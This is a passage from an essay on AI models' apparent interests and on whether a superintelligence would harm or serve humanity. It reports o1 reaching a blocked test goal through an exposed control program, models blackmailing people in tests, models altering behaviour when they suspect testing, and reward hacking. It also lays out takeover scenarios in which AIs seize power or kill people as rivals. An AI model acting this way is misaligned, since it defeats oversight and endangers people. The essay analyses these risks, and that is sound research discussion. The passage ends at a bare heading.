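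Some pairs invented a small task at the start but usually dropped it within a few turns. By contrast, o3 worked on its ant project for ten cycles. This may be partly because Szeider's program gave o3 a lasting memory and prompted it to reflect and plan.

The system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have no section on such conversations, so they don't show whether the pattern changed again. The other studies of free time differ too much for a direct comparison between companies. Szeider's experiment included models from four companies, but he had each model write notes to itself rather than talk to a copy of itself.

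### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents from the site's first 23 days. Most agents ran on a program called OpenClaw, which activated them periodically to read and reply.

In a sample of 300 posts, 103 were about the agent's own work and 93 were about science and technology, mainly AI and cryptocurrency. About 120 promoted something or tried to build a following, and 105 discussed philosophy, psychology, government or similar subjects. Some posts fell into more than one group. Across the whole network, about a tenth of the topics in substantial posts were about AI agents themselves, but those topics accounted for a fifth of the posts.

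The agents did not converse much. Nearly half the comments were spam, pleasantries or stock replies, and about 95 per cent replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. One per cent of the agents produced 76 per cent of the activity.

Some of the posts sounded unhappy. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Emotion-detection software labelled 43 per cent of the emotional posts and comments as fearful, or 25 per cent once the researchers removed the empty ones. The software was trained on human writing, and Dube and colleagues think it was often reacting to the cautious, hedging style of language models. They therefore treat its labels as descriptions of style rather than evidence of feelings.

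To find out why the agents wrote as they did, the researchers examined all the text that OpenClaw assembled for one of them, called Corvus, before it wrote anything. This came to about 25,300 tokens of instructions, descriptions of tools, and files about Corvus and its work. A typical post of 200 tokens would therefore make up less than one per cent of what the agent read:

200 ÷ (25,300 + 200) ≈ 0.8%

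The files included the advice "Have opinions", the statement "You're becoming someone", and an explanation that the agent woke up fresh in every session and that the files were its memory. Moltbook added instructions such as "upvote generously". Agents did not automatically save the posts they read, so an agent that seemed to be learning from another may often have been reacting to what it had just seen.

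Dube and colleagues conclude that the text each agent received largely shaped what it discussed. Their explanation is convincing for the complaints about memory. If you tell a fluent language model that it forgets everything each night and invite it to have opinions, it will probably write something melancholy about forgetting.

The percentages are less convincing as evidence of influence, because the longest part of a text need not have the most effect on the response. An exam paper may have two pages of rules and a one-line question, but students still answer the question. The files also don't easily explain why agents wrote about themselves in 25 per cent of posts on science and technology but only 5 per cent of those on finance, since an agent receives the same files whatever the topic. A much better test, which the researchers suggest but had not yet tried, is to shorten or change the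 files and see whether the agents write about themselves less.

Dube and colleagues also cite a study by Ning Li that found signs of human influence in 54.8 per cent of agents on Moltbook, the so-called AI-only social network. Some posts had no obvious source in the files. One agent compared checking another agent's skills to the way Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet, by examining the chain of people who passed it on. That comparison must have come mainly from the model's training.

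### Interests, echoes or instructions?

All this behaviour could come from real interests, from imitation of human writing, or from the way people trained and instructed the models. These explanations overlap, because a taste that came from training can still be real, just as a man who loves fishing because his father took him every Sunday really does love it.

If an interest is just a lasting tendency to choose some things over others, it should persist when the choices are reworded and extend to new cases. Mythos Preview's preferences meet these criteria fairly well. Its rankings stayed consistent under most rewordings, and its preference for invented languages extended to other invented systems. The spiritual bliss meets them much less well, since it appeared only in certain models and situations. Neither result shows whether the models feel anything.

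If a model has an interest, it should also be willing to give something up for it. In the July tests, researchers made models choose between changes to their own circumstances, such as having a say in their training, and benefits to users. When the only downside was being less helpful, Opus 5 chose the change for itself 41 per cent of the time, slightly more than any earlier model. It almost never did so when a person would suffer more than brief annoyance. But nobody carried out the choices, so the sacrifices were hypothetical.

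Much of this material probably came from human writing. Consciousness, the ship of Theseus and ant colonies are familiar subjects in books and online discussions, and people have written many stories about machines that wonder what they are. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for his agents' behavior, and he warns against treating that behavior as self-awareness.

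Instructions matter too, since Szeider asked the models to explore and they did. He also showed how easily a model's account of itself could change. After the ten cycles, he asked each model to rate its own experience from 1, meaning none, to 10, meaning roughly as rich as a human's. He then gave each model another's history as if it were its own and asked again. Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after its own runs but an average of 9.3 after inheriting Sonnet 4's.

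But instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because Szeider gave every model the same ones and the models behaved differently. His settings made each model strongly favour its most likely next word, which may be one reason all three Opus runs were alike. Grok, however, showed a different pattern in each of its three runs, even with that setting at its strictest.

Models from different companies most likely differ because they were trained differently. Anthropic interviewed versions of Opus 5 from several points in its training. When the model had only learned to predict text, its answers about its situation were far more varied and sometimes incoherent. Most of its views settled early in the training that followed and then changed little.

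Training can also teach a model what to tell researchers. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz thinks Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had practised the answers. In *Claude Opus 5*, he suspects that Opus 5 is simply better at giving the right answers to test questions. Opus 5 described its self-reports as unreliable in 97 per cent of its interview responses, but it may have picked up even that from its training data.

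Finally, the models may suspect that their free time is a test. One of Szeider's Opus agents began by calling itself both the experiment and the experimenter. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined what was happening inside Mythos 5.2 during a large set of safety tests and found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model thought it was in a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, from September, was 36 per cent. Those tests looked for misbehaviour rather than at how models use free time, but a model that has just been told it can do whatever it likes also has reason to suspect it is being watched.

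On balance, the best evidence that today's models have something like interests of their own is their preferences between tasks. What they write about their inner lives is much weaker evidence, because it changes easily with the text they receive.

### Would a superintelligence have similar hobbies?

Every pursuit in these studies is easy for people to understand. The closest to an exception is two copies of a model sending each other emoji for no apparent reason. This would count as a clear but alien pursuit if the models wanted to do it, though they were probably stuck.

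This fits the argument that an AI which learns from human writing will begin with recognisable aims, but it is weak evidence of what such an AI would want after becoming far more capable. The models in Szeider's study are already well behind the best of 2026, and Claude's favourite topics changed noticeably within about a year. A superintelligence might also have learned mostly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, instead of from people.

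The studies would also have had trouble detecting an interest that people could not understand. The agents could express themselves only in text, and researchers sorted that text into categories that made sense to humans. Dube and colleagues could not match 14 per cent of Moltbook's comments to any topic. Most of those were probably too short or too muddled, but a comment that expressed an idea beyond human concepts could easily have been left unmatched too.

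The results on difficulty may be a better guide to the future. Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest tasks to the hardest, Opus 5 had no clear preference, and Mythos 5 preferred the hardest. That is roughly their order from least to most capable. Three models from one company are far too few to establish a pattern. But if models generally like problems near the limit of their abilities, their favourite problems will become harder for people to follow as the models improve. A superintelligence might then spend its time on problems that no human could state. People would still understand why it enjoyed them, just as a parent who knows only school algebra can understand a daughter's love of mathematics.

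## Would it leave humanity alone or use up what people live on?

A superintelligence might work on problems that no human could state, but it would still need computers to think with. Computers need electricity, metal, room and cooling, and people need land, sunlight and a mild climate to grow food. If Bostrom is right about instrumental convergence, almost any such machine would try to acquire more of these resources, and it could destroy humanity by taking them even if it had no interest in people.

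Nate Soares makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

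The argument assumes that the machine wants a great deal, that it does not care whether people live, and that no easier source elsewhere would lead it to leave the Earth alone. People often question the last assumption because the rest of the solar system contains far more energy and metal than the Earth does. Soares replies that the machine could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as each yielded more than the mining used up. A richer source elsewhere would protect people only if it satisfied the machine, or if taking from the Earth required more effort than the resources were worth.

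### How much would it want?

Computing uses a small share of the world's energy today. Data centres consumed 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). That is an average of about 90 gigawatts, or half a per cent of total energy supply.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect a superintelligence to want far more. One is that if an AI went off to run on a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another. Another is that training a model on hard problems rewards it for not giving up. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server, but a fault had kept the server from starting. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had accidentally left exposed,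 and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command to print the secret file.

This shows persistence, but a persistent agent doesn't necessarily want unlimited resources. Once o1 had the file, it had no further use for the server. Yudkowsky has a better argument for unlimited wants, which is that even if a machine wants a hundred different things, it will always have a use for more energy if more energy would always help with just one of them. For example, it might want to be slightly surer of an answer, and it could always run another check. Even a lazy machine might find it easiest to build an assistant that never stops working.

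Competition could also lead AIs to use a lot of resources. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* that competition makes restraint unstable. An AI or a country that chose to stay small could end up at the mercy of one that kept growing. If so, the greedy AIs would determine how fast resources were used even if most AIs were content with very little, unless the others could stop them.

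### How much could the Earth take?

World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Averaged over the year, that is about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17. Thirteen doublings of energy use would nearly match that:

1.9 × 10^13 × 2^13 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 watts

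Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. After 13 doublings, industry would heat the Earth about as much as sunlight does, even if it emitted no carbon dioxide.

The Earth would become dangerous well before that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model in which a planet warms until it gives off as much heat as it gets. The heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 degrees on that scale, and it absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, then:

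```
warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]
```

Today *Q* is about 0.04. Nine doublings would raise it to about 20, which gives a warming of 6°C. The same formula gives the other figures here:

| Doublings | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | Negligible beside greenhouse gases |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
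| 10 | 41 | 12°C | Large areas too hot for people |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C | Oceans may begin escaping into space |
| 13 | 328 | 70°C | Industry gives off about as much heat as sunlight brings |

The model leaves out changes to the atmosphere, so Balbi and Lingam think it probably underestimates the warming. Computers need cooling too, which might make a machine stop early, but a data centre can work in heat that would kill wheat.

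These figures apply to fossil and nuclear energy, which add heat the Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels add much less, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground or the air anyway, but they take up land. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder estimates that the world now uses 18 terawatts, and that thin, short-lived panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000, which is between eight and nine doublings of current use. A solar-powered industry would therefore cover all the land before it overheated the planet. People would get little warning, because half the land would still be free one doubling earlier.

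Energy use grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would double every 41 years, and nine doublings would take about 370 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If energy use grew as fast, nine doublings would take about nine years. He calculates that solar power on its own could double in ten days to a month, because a panel made of thin plastic film can quickly generate as much energy as it took to make.

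Binder warns that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, might hold back the rest of the economy. A copper shortage might too. By his figures, covering all the land would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, three and a half times the world's known resources, though aluminium can replace it in many uses. Even if the expansion took ten times as long as he estimates, a child born at its start could live to see it end.

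### The price of a patch of sunlight

The same numbers can also be reassuring. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a machine able to surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Keeping people alive might take even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food would take more sunlight than that, because crops waste most of the light that falls on a field.

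Yudkowsky replies in an essay that superintelligences would not spare the Earth a little sunlight. He compares them to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he did spend $77 on something, it would mainly be because he wanted it, rather than because he had $170 billion.

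This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the solar system is big enough to keep people safe, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would want people to survive. Arnault's family and his company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. The cathedral was no more use to his business than humanity would be to a superintelligence, but he cared about it at least enough to give away a small part of what he had.

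Besides giving up some sunlight, machines that had to keep the Earth habitable would build their first factories slightly more slowly. The delay matters because the expansion of the universe is slowly carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the machines' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Either way, they would lose well under a billionth of what they could eventually reach.

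### Would very slight care be enough?

In reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if sparing people takes so few resources, an AI would not have to care about them very much to do it. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that protecting landscapes they will never visit and honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks a mind with many messy preferences could easily care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

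Yudkowsky considers human kindness a product of many accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and the fact that they lived mostly among allies and relatives. An AI would not share that history. Christiano argues instead that if ten separate accidents each made people a little kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and another kind of mind would probably have some causes of its own. Language models learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for being helpful. Christiano's argument seems stronger, at least as a reason not to put the chance of slight kindness near zero. It can't show that the chance is high, because humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of.

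Soares also objects that an AI with a faint interest in people might not want to leave them as they are. People who loved dogs bred wolves into pugs, many of which struggle to breathe. Christiano answers that someone trying to help a creature would normally try something else if the creature hated the help.

Caring slightly about people might also make no difference to what an AI does. One of Greenblatt's readers compared it to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. She buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a machine might mildly prefer a world with people in it, but have a stronger preference for whatever it could do with one more galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a different sort of care, which makes an agent willing to give up a little to avoid hurting someone. He says hardly anyone would kill every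 person on a planet to gain a galaxy, even among people who believe in maximising total happiness.

The kind of care a superintelligent AI has for people matters as well as the amount. A reluctance to kill could still restrain an AI that had a very valuable use for the Earth, but a mild preference for having humans around probably would not. Today's models often refuse to harm people, which looks more like reluctance, but some were willing to blackmail people in Anthropic's tests when their goals were under threat.

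Greenblatt puts rough numbers on all this. He assumes that AIs have already seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions. He then gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. He counts several sources of the motive besides kindness, including the hope that aliens might one day trade something to get humans back. After adding deaths from the seizure of power and from AIs that wanted to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. A reader who accepted the general framework put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which would make widespread death the likely result. Neither figure comes from data, so the estimates are mainly useful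 for showing how much depends on one disputed assumption.

Survival under such a machine might also be grim. Greenblatt notes that preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its people, so a machine that cared very little about people might move everyone into shelters and let the oceans boil.

### When machines race one another

An AI's slight care for people would be least likely to protect them if several AIs were competing. Machines that shared the universe peacefully would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but a machine that fell a month behind its rivals could lose everything to them. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since each side might take land and energy from people to win.

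A patient AI might plan to compete with its rivals for resources now and treat people kindly later, once it had made a secure agreement with those rivals. Waiting would be a sensible way to protect most values, because an AI that wanted to write music could wait a thousand years to begin. But people would starve before then if the AI took their farmland.

Soares doubts there would be a long struggle, because he expects one AI to get far ahead quickly. If he is right, that weakens his case a little, since an AI without competitors would not need to hurry.

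### Removing a possible rival

Soares also gives a reason a superintelligence might kill people even if it didn't want their land or atoms. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the first machine than watching everyone indefinitely while clever people looked for ways round the surveillance.

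This argument is much more persuasive for an AI that is only slightly ahead of humanity than for one that is already secure. Training a powerful AI takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so a machine that controlled the chip factories and large power stations could stop people from training another without reading anyone's thoughts. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and be almost certain that people would never seriously inconvenience it. Another participant in the discussion adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people themselves need. A machine with enough resources to keep people alive would therefore probably have enough to guard them as well.

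A very weak AI would hold back for a different reason. Until robots can run the power stations and repair the cables, an AI that killed the people who do this work would soon lose its electricity. The danger of an AI attacking people because it fears them as rivals should therefore be greatest when it no longer needs human workers but does not yet feel safe from humans. If industry grew as fast as Binder expects, that period could be short, but it would still be long enough for an attack.

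Mass killing would be risky for an AI. Greenblatt points out that it might do better by sparing people, because it would keep some as allies while it gathered power. He guesses that seizing and holding power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, not counting cases in which industrial growth killed everyone.

Even a secure machine would have a reason to stop people from building advanced computers if it worried about rivals. People could keep their farms and families under such a ban, but they would lose much of their science and might never learn the exact reason for the ban.

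### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a legal scholar, is more hopeful, based on biology and game theory. He accepts that an AI might have goals that conflict with ours, but he thinks it would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. He argues that powerful creatures with different aims usually settle into one of these arrangements, and that there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

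His examples of cooperation include Ethiopian wolves, which walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone. The wolves apparently find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and may keep other predators away. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart. Most people never think about plankton.

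The game theory argument is that the longer a stronger group tries to destroy a weaker one, the more desperate and inventive the weaker group becomes, so each further step takes more effort. Rival gangs and companies therefore often divide up a market or look for new ones rather than fight to the end. An AI that wanted more electricity might similarly find a new source, or share the existing one to avoid a fight.

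Brennan-Marquez anticipates the reply that a superintelligence could easily win such a fight. He says that greater ability would also make avoidance and cooperation easier, so it gives us no reason to think that destruction would become more likely. Divers with a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might use it only on the jellyfish in front of them.

He is right that being able to destroy something is not a reason to do it. But much of his case weakens as the gap in power grows. Retaliation deters only an opponent it can hurt. The wolves and the monkeys are fairly evenly matched, whereas people could do little to a machine that had factories on several planets. Cooperation depends on the weaker side having something the stronger side cannot get more easily elsewhere. Bees are valuable because nobody can build a cheap replacement for them, and Soares expects a capable enough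 AI to build better partners than humans out of the same atoms. Soares mentions horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented.

When destroying people and avoiding them both take almost no effort, the choice depends on what the machine would gain from the land they occupy. Counting peaceful relationships between species is misleading here, because most of the species that support Brennan-Marquez's argument live in the sea, where people do not build houses or grow wheat. Humans live on sunlit land near water and minerals, where an industrial AI would probably start building.

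A closer comparison is with the large animals that lived where people wanted to farm. Wild mammals now make up only about 4 per cent of the weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up nearly all the rest. Few farmers had anything against the animals they displaced. Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be very destructive, and gives the rainforest as an example. He may well be right that a much more capable AI would probably ignore us, but that is comforting only if the AI also uses few resources or builds somewhere else.

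His case is better for AIs that are not far ahead of people, because human work would still be useful to them and human resistance could still harm them. These AIs would also have the most reason to fear that humanity will build a rival, so they would have strong motives both for and against harming people.

### Would it simply leave?

A machine that needs a lot of resources might well prefer space, as Schmidhuber and Lem's Golem both expected. In the right orbit, sunlight is continuous and there are no storms or neighbours. Leaving Earth need not take very much energy either. Lifting a kilogram completely out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, though real rockets use much more. By comparison, making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 76 megajoules, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*.

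The machine would have to start on the Earth, though, because the mines, power stations and factories are here. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to go from humanity's present level to the full output of the Sun, and the first nine doublings would make the Earth dangerously hot if they all happened on its surface. A careful machine could send a small self-copying factory to the Moon or an asteroid early on and do most of its growing there, but one in a hurry would keep building on the Earth for as long as that was faster. Christiano thinks the by-products of this early rush are a much more likely danger to people than a Dyson sphere, and they could ruin the climate even if every machine intended to leave.

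A machine that left the Earth could still use the Sun's matter and energy. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. A machine that wanted matter and energy would have little reason to pass the Sun by. Soares expects the Earth to freeze once collectors surround the Sun. It might not, because machines that used the energy near the Sun would have to give it off again as heat, and some of that heat would reach us. But plants cannot grow on it, so people would still need a gap in the collectors to let sunlight through.

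Even if a hundred AIs left for the asteroids, one might stay behind to expand, and people would have to live with it unless the others restrained it. An AI that did leave might also worry about rivals, because humans had already built one superintelligence and would still have the factories to build another. Before leaving, it might destroy the factories, guard them, or kill everyone who could use them.

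## If it meant well, could it serve people on their own terms?

Suppose developers built a superintelligence that stayed on Earth and sincerely wanted to do what people asked. People would still have to decide what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that this would be very hard, because the machine would have options that no human could have imagined and that fit our concepts badly.

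No human can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve them in different ways. These humans try to do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a human would consider good care. Conitzer assumes that each arrangement is technically possible and that nobody improves the ants' brains.

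### Seven ways to serve an ant

In the first memoir, humans find deep satisfaction in building bridges for their ant colonies and spearing anteaters. When ants begin dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do and keep building bridges. They resemble an AI trained only to do familiar tasks. The humans could have discovered infectious disease, but their work for the ants never led them to study it.

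The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and they still love killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside ant colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Conitzer points out that the usual examples, such as a paperclip maximiser turning everything into paperclips, seem obvious in hindsight. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them even afterwards.

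In the third, humans are allowed to study the world in their spare time, and they discover a fungus that is killing the ants. But they still only build bridges and kill predators, so the colonies collapse, which leaves the humans more time to study. An AI might behave like this if it had learned to act by copying demonstrations, or if people had forbidden it to act on theories they could not understand.

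In the fourth memoir, humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They eventually manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still die because they cannot escape the predators. The humans find it impossible to explain disease. Conitzer has in mind an AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed.

In the fifth, humans may act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants would recognise. The humans steer infected ants away from the colony, but the rule forbids antifungal treatment because it is too far beyond anything the ants could understand, and many colonies die. This arrangement represents limiting an AI to actions that people can recognise, even if they cannot follow its reasons.

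In the sixth arrangement, the ant hill is sacred, and the humans can do anything else they like to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories, start deflecting meteorites and plan to move the Earth to safety as the Sun ages. Conitzer thinks some people might accept the equivalent for humanity, but he worries about devoting a whole universe of intelligent beings to one species on one planet. The ants might also have liked to live on other planets, in slightly different hills, which the rule would never allow. A sacred concept also might not match anything real. For example, if people told an AI to protect ghosts, it would be unclear what the AI should do.

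Finally, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. The narrator builds spaceships that will carry ants at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that the ants would probably like this. Conitzer connects this memoir with AIs that are uncertain what people want and try to learn it from how people behave. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) attributes the idea for such AIs to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hopes that an uncertain machine would defer to people and let them switch it off. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was even closer to the Council. His machine would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

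Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But then it would follow its own idea of what is good for ants instead of the ants' wishes.

### Does alignment require all of philosophy?

Conitzer finds no memoir completely satisfactory, and he suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". He adapts the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. On this view, people would have to settle all of philosophy, or at least all the questions that make sense, to align a superintelligence really well. For example, they might need to know whether a machine without experiences could find out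 what a human life is like from the inside.

Conitzer puts the most emphasis on whether there are moral facts. If there are, people could leave more to the judgement of a superintelligence that discovered them and cared about them. If there are none, a superintelligence has no independent standard that could make up for bad instructions. Like the philosopher Tim Mulgan, Conitzer warns that the moral truth might leave no place for people. It might be right, for example, to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

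Computer scientists often find decent approximate answers to problems they have little hope of solving exactly, and Conitzer thinks the same may be possible here. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more optimistic. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that people need to "take the next few steps well" without knowing the whole path. A machine does not need sophisticated philosophy to see that people would object if it killed everyone or lied about its motives. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without permanent harm.

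Carlsmith is right that Conitzer's standard is too high for an AI whose mistakes people can correct. But a reader of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* asks what would happen if AIs were better than people at most things but still bad at philosophy. People might not notice until it was too late to stop them.

### Perhaps researchers have a lesser AI in mind

Many talented people work on the approaches in the memoirs, and Conitzer doubts that they are all simply misguided. He suggests that they may be thinking of an AI that is not as far above us as we are above ants, and describes five possibilities:

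- The AI is better than people at everything, but only by a modest amount. A very talented person could almost match it on one subject after a lifetime of study, or humanity could catch up in a few generations.
- It far surpasses people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and could quickly release a deadly organism. In other respects it understands less than we do.
- It imitates people well enough to be dangerous, although its understanding is shallow.
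- It is not superintelligent, but it could build an AI that is.
- It is intellectually far superior to us but has no access to what it is like to be human, so people must somehow supply that information.

Conitzer adds that researchers may prefer these cases because they can do real scientific work on them now, and that some may consider a few of the memoirs good enough.

He finds the second possibility more realistic, because the first requires that unaltered people be able to learn everything important, and he sees no basis for confidence that they can. But there is some reason to take the first seriously. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage will probably come less from computing power than from learning facts about the universe that people haven't. No AI, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of certain notoriously hard computing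 problems. If the gap consists mainly of facts, a patient AI could teach us at least some of them. Chess grandmasters were in roughly that position when they studied AlphaZero's moves.

### Ants cannot complain

People could improve several of the arrangements in the memoirs just by talking. Unlike an ant, a person who had never heard of a fungus could still say, "We are dying and we don't know why. Please stop it by any means that leaves our homes alone." That request would permit the treatment that the rules in the first, third and fifth memoirs prevented.

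General concepts also let people forbid things they have not foreseen. People can object to an anteater farm without having imagined one, because they already know about protection rackets and about firefighters who start fires. Unlike ants, they could give a machine a general rule not to create a danger in order to rescue them from it.

An AI that only informed people could also do much more good than the humans in the fourth memoir, because people can act on advice without accepting the theory behind it. In 1854 the physician John Snow persuaded parish officials in London to remove the handle of a pump he blamed for spreading cholera, even though they doubted his explanation.

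To follow such instructions, a machine would have to know what people meant by them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another has an equivalent of its concepts. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain it differently. One agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into the other's terms if it accounts for everything that separate pieces of the world have in common and can be worked out from any one of those pieces alone.

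One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed box. You can measure it in any corner, and once you know it, knowing how the molecules move in one corner doesn't help you predict how they move in another. Any agent that fully explains how the corners are related must therefore have enough information to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation, and that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

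This is encouraging for concepts like temperature, but it is much less clear that "freedom" or "dignity" meets the conditions. The theorem also covers only things that both agents predict equally well. It doesn't guarantee that a machine could explain the concepts it used to predict things that people can't, so Conitzer's worry about unimaginable options remains.

### Judging a treatment by its results

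People might not need to understand those options if they could judge the results. They took aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Patients still had a good reason to keep taking it, because their headaches went away.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse when it makes sense to leave a decision to someone who knows more but may want something different. They mention doctors, who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. One of their numerical examples fits medicine well. Suppose that a patient has one of two illnesses, which seem equally likely to her. The right treatment is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If she picks a treatment herself, she can expect

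0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

She knows that her doctor would be 80 per cent sure of the first illness if she had it, and 90 per cent sure of the second if she had that one. He would therefore always choose correctly, so she can expect a score of 1 by leaving the choice to him, even if he isn't certain and she doesn't understand how he decides.

Letting an agent make every decision for you requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this is reasonable only if learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted would lead you to share its preferences about all the available acts. Hardly anyone trusts a doctor that much. For limited decisions, an agent with somewhat different values can still be the best choice if it is capable enough.

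A superintelligence would complicate this comparison because it would have greater "reach", meaning that it could do things people cannot and would face situations they never do. It might manipulate people in new ways or conduct high-stakes negotiations at machine speed. A good record on ordinary problems would be poor evidence of how it would act in these cases.

Results can also mislead the people who judge them. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. The drugs did make heartbeats more regular, but when researchers tested two of them against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. No patient could have felt this difference in risk. The researchers found it by comparing hundreds of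 patients on the drugs with hundreds who weren't. Nobody could run such a trial on a plan for the whole planet, because the plan would affect everyone and leave no group for comparison.

A similar problem occurs when people train AIs by rating what they do. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. Raters watched a video and sometimes gave the hand a good mark when it had only moved in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped it.

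Lang and Forré propose to correct for this by modelling the rater's beliefs. Suppose a rater values a grasp at 10 points and wrongly believes she has seen one. Ordinary training credits the 10 points to holding a hand in front of the ball. With a model of her beliefs, the system could credit them to grasping instead. The method assumes that people have a fixed set of features they care about, even if nobody can list them. It could help with the robot hand, but the Council could not use it to find out whether ants would enjoy travelling at nearly the speed of light.

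### Options that people cannot name

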